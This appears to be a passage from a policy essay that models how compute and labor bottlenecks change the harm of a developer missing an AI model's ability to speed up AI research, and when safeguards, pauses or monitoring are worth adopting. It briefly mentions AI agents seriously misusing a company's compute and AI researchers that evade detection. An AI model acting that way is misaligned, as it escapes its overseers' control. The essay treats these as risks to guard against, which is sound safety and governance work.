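The cap of 5.7 makes almost no difference during the first six months, because the company has barely reached it by then. The cap of 2.8 starts to matter much sooner, but a company limited to that speed still makes as much extra progress in nine months as one that accelerates without limit makes in six.

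When bottlenecks cap the pace of AI research, a missed designation does little harm only if the cap is close to the old pace or someone finds the error quickly. A developer therefore can't infer from the cap alone that a mistake would be harmless.

### Capability that waits for more chips

A cap set by compute also rises when the company buys more chips. Take a company with a hundred times its former research labor, two-thirds of the weight on compute and a σ of 0.71. With a fixed stock of chips, it works 2.3 times as fast as its people would alone, so a year-long error allows 1.3 years of extra progress. If its chips triple over that year, it makes about 2.5 years more progress than its people would have made with the same chips. (This ignores the growing difficulty of finding ideas.)

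A company can also improve its algorithms during a compute shortage without noticing, and see the gains only after new chips arrive. This happens in the extreme formula from Cunningham and colleagues, where better algorithms add nothing until training compute catches up with them.

Researchers call this kind of stored potential an overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that restricting training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the restriction ends suddenly and developers can largely catch up to where they would have been. The essay is about government policy, but a chip shortage could end suddenly too, when a large data center opens. A commenter on the essay adds that a shortage may push developers to find more efficient methods, and that if some of these also work at large scale, they could give developers more capability once compute arrives than they would have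 had without the shortage.

The length of a shortage matters too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a pause between two rival countries during which both keep adding compute. If the trailing country secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, which remains paused. If it resumed two years later, it would need only 5.7 months. The capability gap is the same in both cases, but the added compute closes it faster, so the leader has about half as long to react. For the same reason, a developer whose research resumed with far more chips after a shortage would have less time to notice an error.

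If a missed capability can do little until more chips arrive, a developer that finds it before then avoids most of the extra progress. The developer would have to look for the capability directly, for instance by testing new algorithms at several scales and estimating what they would achieve in a larger run.

Measurements of overall pace are a poor substitute, partly because they disagree. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, notes that Anthropic's tests put its recent Mythos models on a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Overall pace is also weak evidence of what AI can do when a shortage of chips holds progress back.

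### Uncertainty about the bottleneck

Nobody knows c, and in the calculation above, planning for its middle value underestimates the expected extra progress from a missed designation. If c is equally likely to be −0.5, 0 or 0.5, extra progress after nine months averages 1.8 years, compared with 1.05 years at c = 0. The average is 18% above the c = 0 figure after six months and 4% above it after three. It is higher because a strong feedback loop adds much more progress than a weak one takes away.

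Even a small chance of acceleration matters when the delay is long. If c = 0.5 has a 10% chance and the other two values have 45% each, the accelerating case accounts for about a third of the expected extra progress after nine months. Capping the speed at 5.7 reduces the effect, but if all three values are equally likely, the average is then 1.4 years, still about 30% above the middle case.

But these averages assume the same delay at every speed. People would probably notice a rapid acceleration sooner than a mild one. If they always found the error by the time research reached six times the old pace, the accelerating case would end after six months with 1.3 years of extra progress. The average for the nine-month row would then be 0.97 years, slightly below the middle case. Uncertainty about the bottleneck therefore raises the expected extra progress only if a rapid acceleration can go unnoticed.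 It is less likely to go unnoticed inside a company than outside it, since the staff would see their own work change.

The case for caution is stronger if the last stretch of progress is by far the most dangerous, as in Gan's scenario. In that case, 1.3 years of extra progress could do much more than three times the harm of 0.44 years.

### What strong bottlenecks would give developers

If compute and labor are strong complements, developers have more time to correct a mistake. A company limited to 1.5 times its old pace needs two years to gain an extra year of progress. At 2.8 times, it needs almost seven months, and at 5.7 times, about two and a half months.

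Restricting compute also slows research more when compute and labor are strong complements. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that regulators could require companies to spend, for example, at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on published safety research, leaving 5% for improving capabilities. A company that had been using half its compute to improve capabilities would have to cut that share tenfold. At σ = 1, with two-thirds of the weight on compute, it would need a hundred times as much research labor to keep its old pace. At σ = 0.71, no amount of labor could bring its research above 28% of that pace.

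People who expect rapid self-improvement can also see compute as a way to influence its pace. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* describes a scenario from Anthropic in which models improve themselves and the supply of compute almost entirely determines the pace.

Restricting compute may become less effective over time. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out, in discussing international agreements, that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for dangerous capabilities, so any limit based on compute has to keep falling. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that AI systems doing research, especially small models that run on consumer hardware, are harder to detect than human researchers.

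If AI progress depends on compute, companies might also be less inclined to race. Forethought argues that a company can currently rule out extremely rapid progress at a rival because it knows roughly how many chips the rival has. Rapid progress from software alone would remove that reassurance, and companies might become less cautious for fear of falling behind.

A company that does find a mistake could also pause to catch up on safeguards, and its research could then need a smaller share of its compute. In Gan's scenario, compute quadruples every year, so a company that starts the same research program a year late can keep to the original pace with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the difference for safety. But a pause gives competitors time to catch up, and if the company later put half its compute into research again, it would progress faster than it had originally planned.

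All this weakens the case for treating a failure to detect research uplift as uniquely harmful. Forethought ranks AI that greatly speeds up AI research among the most dangerous capabilities, largely because it could quickly lead to all the others. If bottlenecks keep the speed-up small, that reason is much weaker. Missing a model's ability to help with biological weapons could then easily be worse, because that harm doesn't depend on how fast the developer's next model arrives.

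### How sure should a developer be before it acts?

A developer also has to consider the burden of safeguards it might not need. Let C be the harm from a missed designation and B the burden of the safeguards, both measured in years of unguarded extra progress. If the safeguards would prevent all of that harm, they are worth adopting when the probability that the model has the capability is above B/C.

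If B is 0.1 years, an arbitrary figure, the probabilities are:

| Delay | Fading | Steady | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 23% | 14% | 8% |
| 9 months | 19% | 10% | 3% |

With a six-month delay, strong bottlenecks about triple the probability at which the developer should act, but it is still well below 50%. When safeguards are burdensome, the bottleneck can determine whether they are worth adopting at all. If B is 0.5 years and the delay is six months, the developer should act at a probability of 38% in the accelerating case and 71% in the steady case. In the fading case, the burden of the safeguards exceeds the harm from the error, so they aren't worth adopting even if the developer is certain of a crossing.

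The right standard of proof therefore depends on the safeguard. Thorough logging is useful even if AI never speeds up research much. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends tools that detect AI agents seriously misusing a company's compute, and these would be useful in that case too. Forethought proposes pausing development if its pace doubles, unless much stronger protections are in place. A pause needs better evidence, and skeptics who expect the speed-up to fade can reasonably object to it.

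Some rules would have little effect if skeptics of rapid AI progress are right. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing companies to use only models at least nine months old for AI research. This would slow research a great deal if models improve quickly, but very little if they improve slowly, because a nine-month-old model would then be nearly as good as a new one. IFP similarly recommends agreeing in advance on thresholds that would trigger a response. People who doubt that AI will ever reach a threshold have less reason to oppose a rule that applies only if it does.

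A developer that wants to justify waiting by citing a bottleneck should have evidence that the bottleneck exists at its own company, because general arguments won't settle the question. Toner and colleagues observe that when nobody has yet run into a bottleneck, it is hard to tell whether there is none or it just hasn't begun to matter.

### Which findings would change the cost most?

A company can check its models more often without waiting for economists to agree about σ, because finding errors sooner would reduce the extra progress whichever side is right. Cutting the delay from nine months to three removes 88% of that progress in the accelerating case, 67% in the steady case and about half in the fading one. By comparison, learning that c is 0 rather than 0.5 would lower the estimate for a nine-month delay by 73%.

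Evidence about c would matter next, especially for companies that can't shorten the delay. In principle, one can estimate c by measuring the speed of progress twice. A company that starts at 2.4 times its old pace stays at that speed if c is 0, but reaches about 4 times its old pace after a year's worth of further progress if c is 0.5. Current measurements are too imprecise to distinguish these two cases reliably. The two resulting speeds differ by a factor of only 1.65, while the top of METR's range for Anthropic is 2.6 times the bottom.

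Companies could also find out how much capability they would gain from larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues ask for estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several scales, which would show whether new algorithms help more as runs grow. The more a company's algorithms gain from scale, the more reason it would have to reassess its models before new chips arrive. Cunningham and colleagues also want companies to publish how much of their research spending goes to running AI, because they found no data on this.
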